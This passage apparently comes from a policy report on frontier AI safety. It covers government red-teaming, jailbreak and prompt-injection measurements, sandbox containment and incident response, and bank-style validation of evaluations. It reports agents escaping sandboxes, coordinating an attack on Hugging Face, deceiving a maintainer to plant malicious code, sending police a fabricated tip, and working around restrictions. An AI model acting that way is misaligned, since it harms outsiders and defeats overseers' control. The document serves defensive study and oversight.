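The record should also include harmless requests that the safeguards blocked. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) points out that a model that refused everything would get a perfect score if tested only on harmful requests, so its index also scores how often models answer harmless ones. Blocking too much can hinder legitimate work. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen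 information during a hantavirus outbreak.

### The government red-teaming of OpenAI and Anthropic

The best public example of this testing is the work that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did with OpenAI and Anthropic, which both companies described on 12 September 2025. NIST credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" at the two companies. According to AISI, the work was meant to teach governments about AI's risks and help developers secure their systems, and neither agency set out to pass or fail the companies.

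OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, in July 2025. CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system worked, and later red-teamed the released version. It found two new security vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

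At first CAISI thought that the product's other defences made both flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The episode is a good argument for red teams with mixed skills, because a software security specialist could reasonably have dismissed the flaws as unexploitable, and a specialist in AI models might never have found them.

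The second project lasted longer, from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with reduced safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately, and turned off the system that bans accounts. The teams met about once a week. After AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and AISI attacked them again.

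AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI made engineering fixes, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its filters further. It also used the universal jailbreaks AISI had found to improve and measure its monitoring. By testing the whole product, AISI found settings that let harmful material in or out without any filter checking it, which a team testing only the model would have missed.

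OpenAI published no repair times for AISI's reports, but it reported AISI's view that the safeguards had become much stronger. By the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. Effort is the right measure, but OpenAI did not give the number of hours or alerts.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI and AISI tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the company's filters for spotting jailbreaks, including some on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Testers received models with protections ranging from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. They also had design documents and a list of known weaknesses,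 and could see the filters' scores as they worked. The teams were in contact daily at critical times.

The weaknesses included prompt injection (hidden instructions that redirect a model), harmful requests disguised by encoding or other obfuscation, and several universal jailbreaks. The testers also built an automated system that improved its own attacks. Anthropic did not say how many weaknesses there were or how long repairs took. It reported patching the prompt injection flaws. In response to one universal jailbreak, it restructured the whole safeguard architecture, because blocking that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness in place.

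Anthropic also recommends giving testers deep access and working with them over a long period, since a single evaluation is less likely to reveal complex flaws. The agencies also challenged the evidence behind Anthropic's threat models and its plans for monitoring and rapid response. Both accounts come from companies with an interest in showing that their fixes worked, and neither includes success rates from before and after the fixes. The accounts are good evidence that outside teams find flaws developers missed, but weaker evidence of how strong the safeguards were afterwards.

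### Gray Swan's measurements

A company can find current figures in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup. Gray Swan has used private test questions to measure how well 54 models resist jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and it reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The table lists three models from November 2026 and the number of attempts an attacker would need for a 50% chance of success if attempts were independent.

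| Model | Chemical: success per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Biological: success per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 50 | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 30 | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 12 | 6.2% | 11 |

Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can improve by learning from failures or keep failing by repeating a bad idea. But even the lowest rate in the table would not stop someone who could try fifty times without being banned. The tracker also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica, which gave no figures for this.

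It did report that, within 15 prompt injection attacks on AI agents, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

In Gray Swan's public contest of 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Of the 24 ranked models, GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI rated Critical, was the hardest to break, at 0.3% per attempt, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. A company worried about a skilled attacker should therefore look at how this smaller group does against its model, rather than at the overall success rate.

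### What an attack success rate shows

An attack success rate is useful for comparing models that face the same attacks under the same conditions, and for checking whether a fix helped. It is a poor estimate of the chance that a real attacker will succeed, because that depends on the attacker's skill and persistence and on how quickly the company notices.

How models rank can depend on the kind of attack. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models for Cisco with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently under the two methods. They concluded that a success rate from single prompts may not be enough to base security decisions on. Cisco sells security products, but a company can check the finding by running both kinds of attack on its own models.

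Testers can also estimate how much a successful attack costs. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. An attack that worked in every field cost $58 to develop against xAI's Grok 4.5, and jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

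A company can compare a dollar figure with the attacker's budget in its threat profile. Even $14,000 is little money for a ransomware gang. FAR.AI says its figures describe a low-effort attacker with its own tools. It also says that for some models, expert knowledge multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI held back some attacks, and it doesn't treat a model that resisted the rest as secure.

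A measured success rate of zero needs the same caution. If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in about 70 attempts. The model's answers may be wrong even when an attack succeeds, so testers should have a specialist check whether those answers would help the attacker in the threat profile.

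Success rates also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test of biological safeguards change from day to day, and cites this as evidence that developers keep modifying the filters around their models. A company should therefore record the date and exact configuration of every test, and repeat the test when the model or a filter changes.

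### Internal and government red teams

A government team has information about real attackers that a company can't easily get. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic combined its engineering with the expertise of the National Nuclear Security Administration and the Energy Department's national laboratories to build a filter for nuclear misuse. It has applied the filter to conversations with Claude and planned to share the design through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In a smaller example from chemistry, government specialists helped decide the scope and question types of Scale AI's benchmark, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026).

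In both cases, the company received some of the government's knowledge in a form it could use. In a classified test, however, the company might learn that a safeguard failed without learning which request got through, and would then have to search for the weakness itself.

An internal team works for the company that wants to launch the model, and it may share the designers' assumptions about which flaws matter. Public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a flaw, can partly fix this. Anthropic combines them with expert teams and finds that the bounties bring in many varied reports, while the experts find subtler weaknesses.

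An internal team's main advantages over a government team are time and access. AISI's work with OpenAI ran for about three months, while the government's access under the June 2026 order lasts 30 days at most. An internal team can start during training and continue after release. It can change a filter and attack it again the same day, and it can study real attempts at misuse in the company's traffic. A government team can do these things only as far as the developer allows. For example, OpenAI had to build special test configurations for AISI.

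Deep access makes it harder to judge the risk from outsiders, however. AISI could read the monitors' reasoning and didn't risk a ban, so some of the failures it found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover. An internal team always has this problem. When it finds an attack using inside knowledge, it should fix the weakness, but before deploying the fix, it should have someone without that knowledge try to find the same attack from an ordinary account, with monitoring and bans switched on. The time that person needs is a better guide to the remaining risk than the time the insiders needed.

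## Keeping tests contained and responding to incidents

Testing a model can itself cause harm. A realistic cyber test gives an agent (a model that acts through software tools) much of what it needs to attack a computer, often with its refusals removed. Testers run it many times, sometimes for hours, with few people watching. Testers usually rely on a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep the agent away from real systems. In 2026 agents escaped from several sandboxes, and in other tests the testers had connected the agent to the internet themselves.

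OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga. He puts the true number at over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, including Australia's Medicare portal. Unlike cheating within a test, which makes the score unreliable, these incidents affected people who had no part in the test.

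### Three incidents

In July, OpenAI ran internal cyber tests on research models with reduced safeguards. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An investigation by METR, described in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this coordination. By August, OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework.

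AISI, the UK institute, had deliberately allowed internet access to see how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, and it had switched off the filters that block malicious behaviour. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers from its systems. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that in 10 of 122 runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions and traced 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. Another left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and some of those agents found the messages and used them.

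AISI believes nobody was harmed. It listed several causes of the incident. The instructions didn't forbid social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack), and the monitoring wasn't designed to follow a test while it ran. The task was also nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards more "creative" methods.

Anthropic's October disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covered less dramatic behaviour over a wider range of work. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. On 18 July, for example, one model sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip, which went undetected for 72 days. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

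According to TechRadar, Anthropic mainly blamed its incidents on operational failures and on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Test machines were connected to the live internet because Anthropic and an evaluation partner misunderstood each other, but the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

### The federal definition of a control incident

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October cover such cases. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests. The six companies in the White House Accord have separately promised to prevent unexpected system access.

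NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit limits set by its operator. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable risk of one. The practices build on the general advice in Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues' *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025). An ordinary cyber incident targets a computer system or its data, but in a control incident the AI system is the source of the harm, which need not involve hacking and could be, for example, an unauthorised payment.

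Because the definition includes implicit limits, AISI's case qualifies even though nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The agents that picked up another agent's messages are harder to classify. An action counts as instructed if the instruction came from the operator or "any adversarial source", and the agencies don't say whether another test agent is such a source. TechRadar objects to excluding instructed actions because this also leaves out actions caused by prompt injection. A company can avoid the problem by using the federal definition for its reports to government and a broader trigger for its own response, since it needs to stop the agent whether or not the action meets the federal definition.

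The federal text will probably change. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general guide for AI and may add a part on misuse and malfunction. A framework based on the October practices should therefore cite them as version 1.0.

### Preparing

Before a test starts, testers should give the agent only the access its task requires, set up machines that they discard after one use, and limit network traffic to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The security team should therefore fix even minor faults that it might normally leave until the next round of maintenance, because the agent will make several hundred attempts to break into systems.

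The agencies also want people and AI systems to attack the controls before anyone relies on them. They would use AI systems for this only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems, because the test could otherwise cause the kind of incident the sandbox is meant to prevent.

The agent should also receive clear instructions about what is in scope. One more sentence in AISI's prompt might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but a prompt is a weak barrier. Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or on the model's built-in safeguards. The instructions should also be accurate, because a model told that a real network is a simulation has less reason to leave a stranger's server alone.

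For every hour that agents are running, the internal framework should name someone who can stop them without the test team's consent. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA gave similar advice on 30 November about outside attackers who use AI agents, urging organisations to designate the people authorised to contain an attack. Starting a test should take more authority than stopping it. Under the federal practices, a run should begin only after a structured risk assessment, and only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover many runs, so it should list the model versions, tools and network access it covers, and anything beyond that list needs a new assessment.

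The company also has to check that its stop order works. Homeland Security Newswire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which the operator tells the agents to stop, then confirms that they have lost access to every system and have stopped acting. The drill should include agents working as a team, as they did at OpenAI. It should also cut off their tools and credentials, because an agent that ignores a written order can keep acting as long as its tools work.

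### Detecting

Under the third practice, the operator defines what each agent may do and then monitors four layers: the model, the harness, the machine it runs on and the network. The monitoring covers the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The practices also suggest canaries, which are decoys such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires, so any use of the password shows that an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't have.

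ExecutiveGov reported that participants at NIST's May workshop thought traditional monitoring of networks, machines and accounts could miss unauthorised agent actions. That is a good reason to read transcripts as well, but traditional monitoring is still worth doing, because the first sign of trouble at AISI was data leaving the network.

The fourth practice is to protect the monitors. Agents must have no access to the monitors or their logs, and the company should red-team the monitors. It should also treat a model's output as a possible attack on whatever reads it. Many companies use a second AI model to review transcripts, and a transcript could contain instructions that mislead the reviewer.

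TechRadar criticises the four layers for leaving out identity, meaning the accounts, permissions and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. This omission matters little in a sealed test with only fake accounts, but much more in internal use, where an agent may hold real credentials. Logs from the systems an agent signs in to are also useful evidence, because the agent didn't write them.

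For each test, the framework should list the logs, who can alter them, and how long the company keeps them. CISA's November alert recommends a separate, tamper-protected platform for security logs, which would suit test logs as well. The framework should also set a deadline for reviewing the actions that live monitoring let through. A weekly check of everything Claude had submitted to outside websites would probably have found the Philadelphia tip in July.

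### Responding

The response should begin automatically, because people may be too slow to do it by hand. Elastic, a security company, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, MeriTalk reported. The practices call for shutting down the affected run and pausing similar agents. The Vanguard USA adds that the shutdown policy should also cover control failures and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. A test should therefore stop if its monitor crashes, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

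Shutting down one machine may not be enough, because an agent can be active in several connected services. The company also has to revoke every credential the agent reached, rebuild the affected environments and look for hidden ways back in.

The fifth practice is to preserve the model's weights, the test environment, the logs, and the actions that the controls rejected, as far as the investigation needs them. This can conflict with the advice to use each machine only once. If the system deletes each machine at the end of a run, a shutdown may destroy the evidence, so the company should copy logs elsewhere during the run and freeze a suspect machine instead of deleting it.

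*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* argues that public data leaves out some of the most useful evidence, such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history. It sorts causes into system-related (such as dangerous training data), contextual (such as prompt injection) and cognitive (such as misunderstanding a request). AISI's missing instructions and near-impossible task would count as contextual. The cognitive causes remain unsettled because AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, a question investigators could not have tried to answer without the reasoning records.

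The practices recommend having people verify the key facts and models from a different family cross-check them. National Law Review warns lawyers that keeping records of reasoning and rejected actions may conflict with privacy rules or the company's own schedule for deleting data, and that the federal document doesn't address legal privilege. The company should settle these questions before an incident.

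Counting an automatically stopped run as a failure could understate the agent's capability score, because an agent that reaches beyond its test limits may be making one of its strongest attempts. The team should record the run as interrupted and repeat it once the containment gap is closed.

### Recovering

Before any agent restarts, the seventh practice requires the company to rebuild from versions of the model, harness and tools that it has verified. The company then checks that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the stronger controls would have caught the incident. It can test the stronger controls by replaying the recorded actions against them. Running the agent again is a weaker check, because the agent may act differently the second time.

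Clean reruns can still be useful if the company does enough of them. AISI's agents acted against outsiders in 8.2% of runs. If a company had the same rate and its fix did nothing, it would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 35 independent runs without an incident. So 35 clean runs are fair evidence that the rate has fallen. Showing that it has fallen below 1% takes about 300 clean runs. The company should do these reruns in a sealed copy of the environment, because a failed fix on the live internet would mean another incident.

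If the incident happened during training, the company's recovery can make the model worse. For example, penalising the model only for the unauthorised actions that a monitor caught also rewards actions that the monitor misses, so the next incident may be harder to notice. The agencies therefore ask for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

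The framework should require a signed record of the restart decision, including the remaining risk and who accepted it. Internal validators can then compare the record with the after-action report. The person who signs should be senior to the person who stopped the run, and preferably not responsible for the launch date.

### Reporting

The last three practices are about notifying affected parties, the government and the public. A company should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. It should also meet its legal reporting duties, such as those to CISA, and then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The voluntary report should explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and what it broke into. Where appropriate,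 the company should inform the public as early as feasible.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at the May workshop, separates formal notification of a government body from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. An internal framework should have a route for each. Formal notification needs a named official contact, a deadline and someone authorised to send the report without waiting for the communications department. The ongoing exchange can include near-misses that no law requires anyone to report.

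Companies have been slow to disclose incidents. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May. AISI's incident became public within eight days. The Vanguard USA reported that a bill in the US Senate would give big Pentagon AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents. A company could adopt the same limit voluntarily. But a deadline that starts when the company finds the incident would not have helped the Philadelphia police, since most of the delay in that case came before anyone at Anthropic knew.

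TechRadar's main complaint, that the practices are written for AI developers and neglect their victims, is only partly fair. The document tells developers to notify third parties and to set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them. But it gives little guidance to a company that finds somebody else's agent in its systems, so a deployer has to plan for that itself.

### Realism and containment after the UK incident

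AISI had a good reason to give agents open internet access, since a capable human attacker has it too. On 1 October, it described a rebuilt test environment in which agents no longer get that access by default, and said that work remained. Muncaster lists the lessons behind the change: someone has to justify internet access for each test, a monitor has to be able to block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and the designers have to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task.

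Open access is a poor default, as the rate in the July test shows. A test with 40 tasks and 20 attempts at each has 800 runs, and at the July rate of 8.2%, about 66 of them would involve actions against outsiders. Clear rules and solvable tasks would probably lower the rate, but even 1% would mean eight incidents.

Without internet access, the agent can no longer read documentation, download a tool it lacks or look up recent research on a flaw, so the test may measure how well the testers stocked the machine. Testers can use several arrangements between a sealed machine and an open connection.

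| Network access | What the test can measure | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Skill with the tools already installed | Research, new tools and online services |
| Frozen copy of selected websites and software | Most research and tool use | Anything newer than the copy, and anything that needs a live service |
| Approved addresses through a monitored gateway | Use of current information from those sites | Other sites; an approved site may still offer a way to affect outsiders |
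| Open internet with live monitoring | The conditions closest to a real attacker's | Outsiders are harmed if the monitor reacts too late |

A company can use different arrangements for different tests, starting with a sealed machine. If the model crosses the danger threshold offline, the company needs no riskier test, because internet access would rarely make an agent less capable. An offline failure is less conclusive, especially near the threshold, so the company can repeat those tasks with a frozen copy of the relevant sites, and then with a gateway if the result is still unclear. Open access would be justified only if none of these arrangements can answer the question. Tests of attacks that depend on deceiving people don't need it, since the testers can recruit volunteers and give them accounts on a closed system.

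Anthropic's complete suspension is simpler to enforce and protects outsiders better than AISI's case-by-case approach. If the suspension lasts, Anthropic will have to allow for a larger gap between its test scores and what an attacker could achieve. AISI's approach keeps tests more realistic but relies on its monitor reacting in time, which is hard to guarantee against agents whose persistence has already surprised AISI.

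Either change also means that new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If a company tested last year's model with internet access and this year's without, the new model could score lower and still be more dangerous. Before the company argues that the new model adds no risk, it should retest the old one in the new environment.

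## Independent checks: validation teams, auditors and boards

A company that discards a test run or moves an alert threshold may have good reasons, but the people who made the change are poorly placed to judge them. Internal validation gives that job to colleagues who did not make the change, and an external auditor and a board committee can then check the validators' work. The company pays all of them, so none is fully independent. How independent they are depends on whom they report to, how the company pays them, what they can see, and whether they can delay a release.

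### What makes a check independent

A validator who reports to the head of testing has to tell their boss when the boss's work is wrong. The validator should report to someone outside the teams that build and test the model, preferably someone who doesn't gain from an early launch. In a small company that may leave only the chief executive, who usually does gain, so the validator also needs a direct route to the board.

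Pay can compromise validators' independence even if they have a good reporting line. If they get the same launch bonus as everyone else, they lose money when a serious fault they find delays the launch. Company shares create a similar incentive and are harder to remove from their pay. But the company can at least base validators' bonuses on the quality of their reviews rather than on launch dates.

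Validators also need the complete transcripts, the scoring code, the runs that the test team discarded, and the model, including its reduced-safeguard version. If they have only the test report, they can check little more than its arithmetic.

A validator who can only advise will probably lose the argument in the week before a launch. A workable rule is to hold the release while a serious finding is open, unless a named executive overrules the validator in writing and the board sees the document. The override lets the company go ahead when the validator is wrong.

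### The bank guidance of 2011

American bank regulators worked through these questions long before AI companies had to. Banks use formulas to predict which borrowers will default or how much a trading desk could lose in a day, and a bad formula can cost them a lot of money. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. The guidance uses "model" for any method that turns data into quantitative estimates, not only AI. "Model risk" is the risk of harm from estimates that are wrong or misused.

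The regulators built the guidance around "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. These people need the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence. The regulators suggested checking influence by looking for actual cases where a bank changed a model, or stopped using it for some purpose, because of validation. If an AI company's validators have changed nothing in two years, either the test team is unusually good or the company is ignoring its validators.

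The regulators treated independence as a way to get incentives right. They accepted that developers might be best placed to do some of the validation, as long as an independent party reviewed that work critically and did further checks. AI companies will need the same flexibility, because sometimes the only people who understand a difficult hacking test are those who wrote it.

The regulators were more sceptical of challenges from a model's users, who seldom question a result that suits them. In an AI company, a product manager will question a test result much more if it puts the new model over a danger threshold than if it puts the model under.

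Validation has three elements. The first is a review of conceptual soundness, in which validators examine the design, data and assumptions, and vary the inputs to see whether the output moves more than it should. The second is ongoing monitoring, which checks that the model still works as intended once the bank is using it. Validators confirm that the data and code are right, compare the output with that of an alternative model, and study "overrides", the cases where staff ignored or altered the model's answer. Frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revision.

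The third element is outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank's formula forecasts a daily loss that its traders should exceed on one day in a hundred. Over a year of about 250 trading days, they should exceed it two or three times. If they exceed it ten times, the formula is almost certainly wrong. Banks call this back-testing, and it has to use data from a period that the developers did not use to build the formula.

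If validators found significant deficiencies in a model, the bank was to bar it or tightly restrict its use until the developers had fixed them. If the developers couldn't fix them, the bank was to reject the model. Risk-control staff could also restrict a model's use, and any exception they granted from normal validation was to be temporary. Internal auditors judged whether the whole system was rigorous, but auditors who had done some of the validation were to stay out of that judgement. The board held ultimate responsibility and had to make sure that the total risk from models stayed within its tolerance.

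### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) formally rescinded the old text. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

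The new text has no section on the board. It also allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but older kinds of AI, such as machine-learning credit scores, are still covered.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of generative and agentic AI (National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* outlines it). The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. One of its six parts, "assurance", covers evidence that controls still work. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists red-team testing,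 independent challenge and audit under this heading. It also reports the OCC's view that human reviewers may need the expertise, information, time and authority to halt an action, and that a large volume of approvals can make their oversight worthless.

None of this applies to AI developers, which aren't banks. A developer that wants a manual for its validators should probably still use the 2011 text, because it is far more detailed, and say openly that the regulators have withdrawn it. The exclusion of generative AI matters less here than it seems to, because the validators would examine the evaluation, a procedure that takes in test results and estimates how dangerous an AI model is. That is quite close to what the regulators meant by a model in 2011.

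### A bank-style review of one evaluation

In the hypothetical hacking test from the discussion of thresholds, the AI model succeeded in 620 of 1,000 attempts (62%), and the danger threshold was 66%. Suppose the test team treated all the attempts as independent and concluded that the model was under the threshold.

The validator first establishes which attacker the test concerns, what the team is claiming, and when the company wrote down the threshold. If somebody changed the threshold after seeing the scores, the validator records that as the first finding.

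The validator next assesses conceptual soundness, first by asking a hacking specialist from outside the test team to try a sample of the tasks and say whether they resemble what the attacker would have to do, and then by checking the statistics. Once the calculation allows for the correlation between attempts at the same task, the interval reaches 67.5%, so the team's conclusion doesn't follow even if the score of 62% is right.

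The validator also changes one condition at a time, by rewording the instructions, increasing the budget, or adding a tool. If rewording the instructions moves the score by five points, the test is too unstable to settle a four-point gap.

In process verification, the validator checks that the team tested the version the company is about to release, and that a fresh run of twenty tasks from the stored settings gives about the same result. The validator also reads the logs. Suppose a software fault stopped 15 of the 200 tasks at the first step on every attempt, and the scoring program counted those 75 crashes as failures. Excluding the crashes, the model succeeded in 620 of 925 attempts, or 67%, which is over the threshold. The validator shouldn't simply adopt the new figure, since the broken tasks might have been unusually hard. The test team has to repair them and run them again.

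To benchmark a result, the validator compares it with another measure of the same ability, such as an outside tester's score. A large difference is a reason to investigate, though the other test may be the faulty one. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, because questions from both tests may have leaked into the training data.

The validator then lists the overrides, meaning the runs that somebody excluded or re-marked by hand. Excluding a success that the model got by cheating is legitimate. But if eleven of twelve overrides lowered the score, someone outside the team should re-mark those runs without knowing the first decision.

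In the written report, the validator states that the evidence does not support the conclusion, lists the needed repairs, and sets conditions that apply until the team has made them. Following the 2011 rule, the company would meanwhile treat the model as over the threshold and apply the corresponding safeguards. The validator only has to show that the company hasn't established that the model is safe, not prove that the model is dangerous.

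### Where the bank analogy fails

The review above leaves out back-testing, the most objective of the bank methods, because an AI company has few outcomes to compare with its predictions. A trading desk produces a result every day, while an AI developer judges a model to be under some threshold perhaps ten times a year. The developer may never learn which of those judgements were wrong, because attackers don't report what helped them.

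Even if a reviewer always learned whether its judgements were right, ten judgements would be too few to show that its method is reliable. A method that is wrong one time in twenty would get all ten right about 60% of the time, and one that is wrong one time in five would still do so about 11% of the time, so ten correct judgements don't rule out a fairly bad method.

The 2011 guidance offers a partial remedy. For models whose predictions take years to check, it recommends adding "early warning" measures that produce results soon after the model goes into use. Before each release, an AI test team could record the score it expects outside testers to get, how much it expects better tools to raise that score within three months, and how many hours it expects a fresh red team to need to break the safeguards. After five releases, the validator would have fifteen comparisons. If outsiders did better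 than forecast in thirteen, the team is underestimating its models. These comparisons don't directly measure the risk of catastrophe, but they test the judgement the company relies on.

Frontier models also differ in how fast they change. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year and a new validation after any material change. A frontier model may change materially every few weeks, and its behaviour can change after release when customers connect new tools. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC now recognises that validation at a single point in time may not be enough for such systems.

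Validators can hardly check everything for every version of a model. A company could review the test method in depth twice a year, since the tasks and software change more slowly than the model does. For each new version, validators would then check only the logs, the overrides and any change to the set-up. A surprisingly high or low score would trigger the full review.

AI companies should be wary of borrowing the 2026 exception for urgent business needs. A bank that finds a fault in a credit formula can stop using it the next day and absorb the losses, but a developer can't take back model weights it has published.

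The last difference is who gets hurt. The 2011 regulators could appeal to a bank's self-interest, because the bank as a whole bears the cost of a bad model. When an AI model makes a cyberattack possible, most of the victims are outside the company. A bank's finance director wants to know if the formula is wrong, and so is a natural ally of its validators. An AI company's validators may have no such ally, which is a strong reason to bring in an auditor and the board.

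### The Accord's four layers and their dates

The White House Accord of 29 September does bring them in. Its text takes up one page, with another for signatures, and as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
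2. an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work and sees that problems get fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same things;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The second layer comes closest to internal validation, but it covers controls and monitoring, not whether the capability tests are sound. A signatory that wants full validation has to add it to the team's duties.

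The Accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House statement.

| Date | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whom the team reports to, and whether it can delay a release |
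| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor examines, and by when |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How specific the roadmap has to be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | What follows if it doesn't meet |

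The board commitment is the weakest, because each company says only that it "will aim to have" its committee meet by that date (statement quoted in CNA, 2026).

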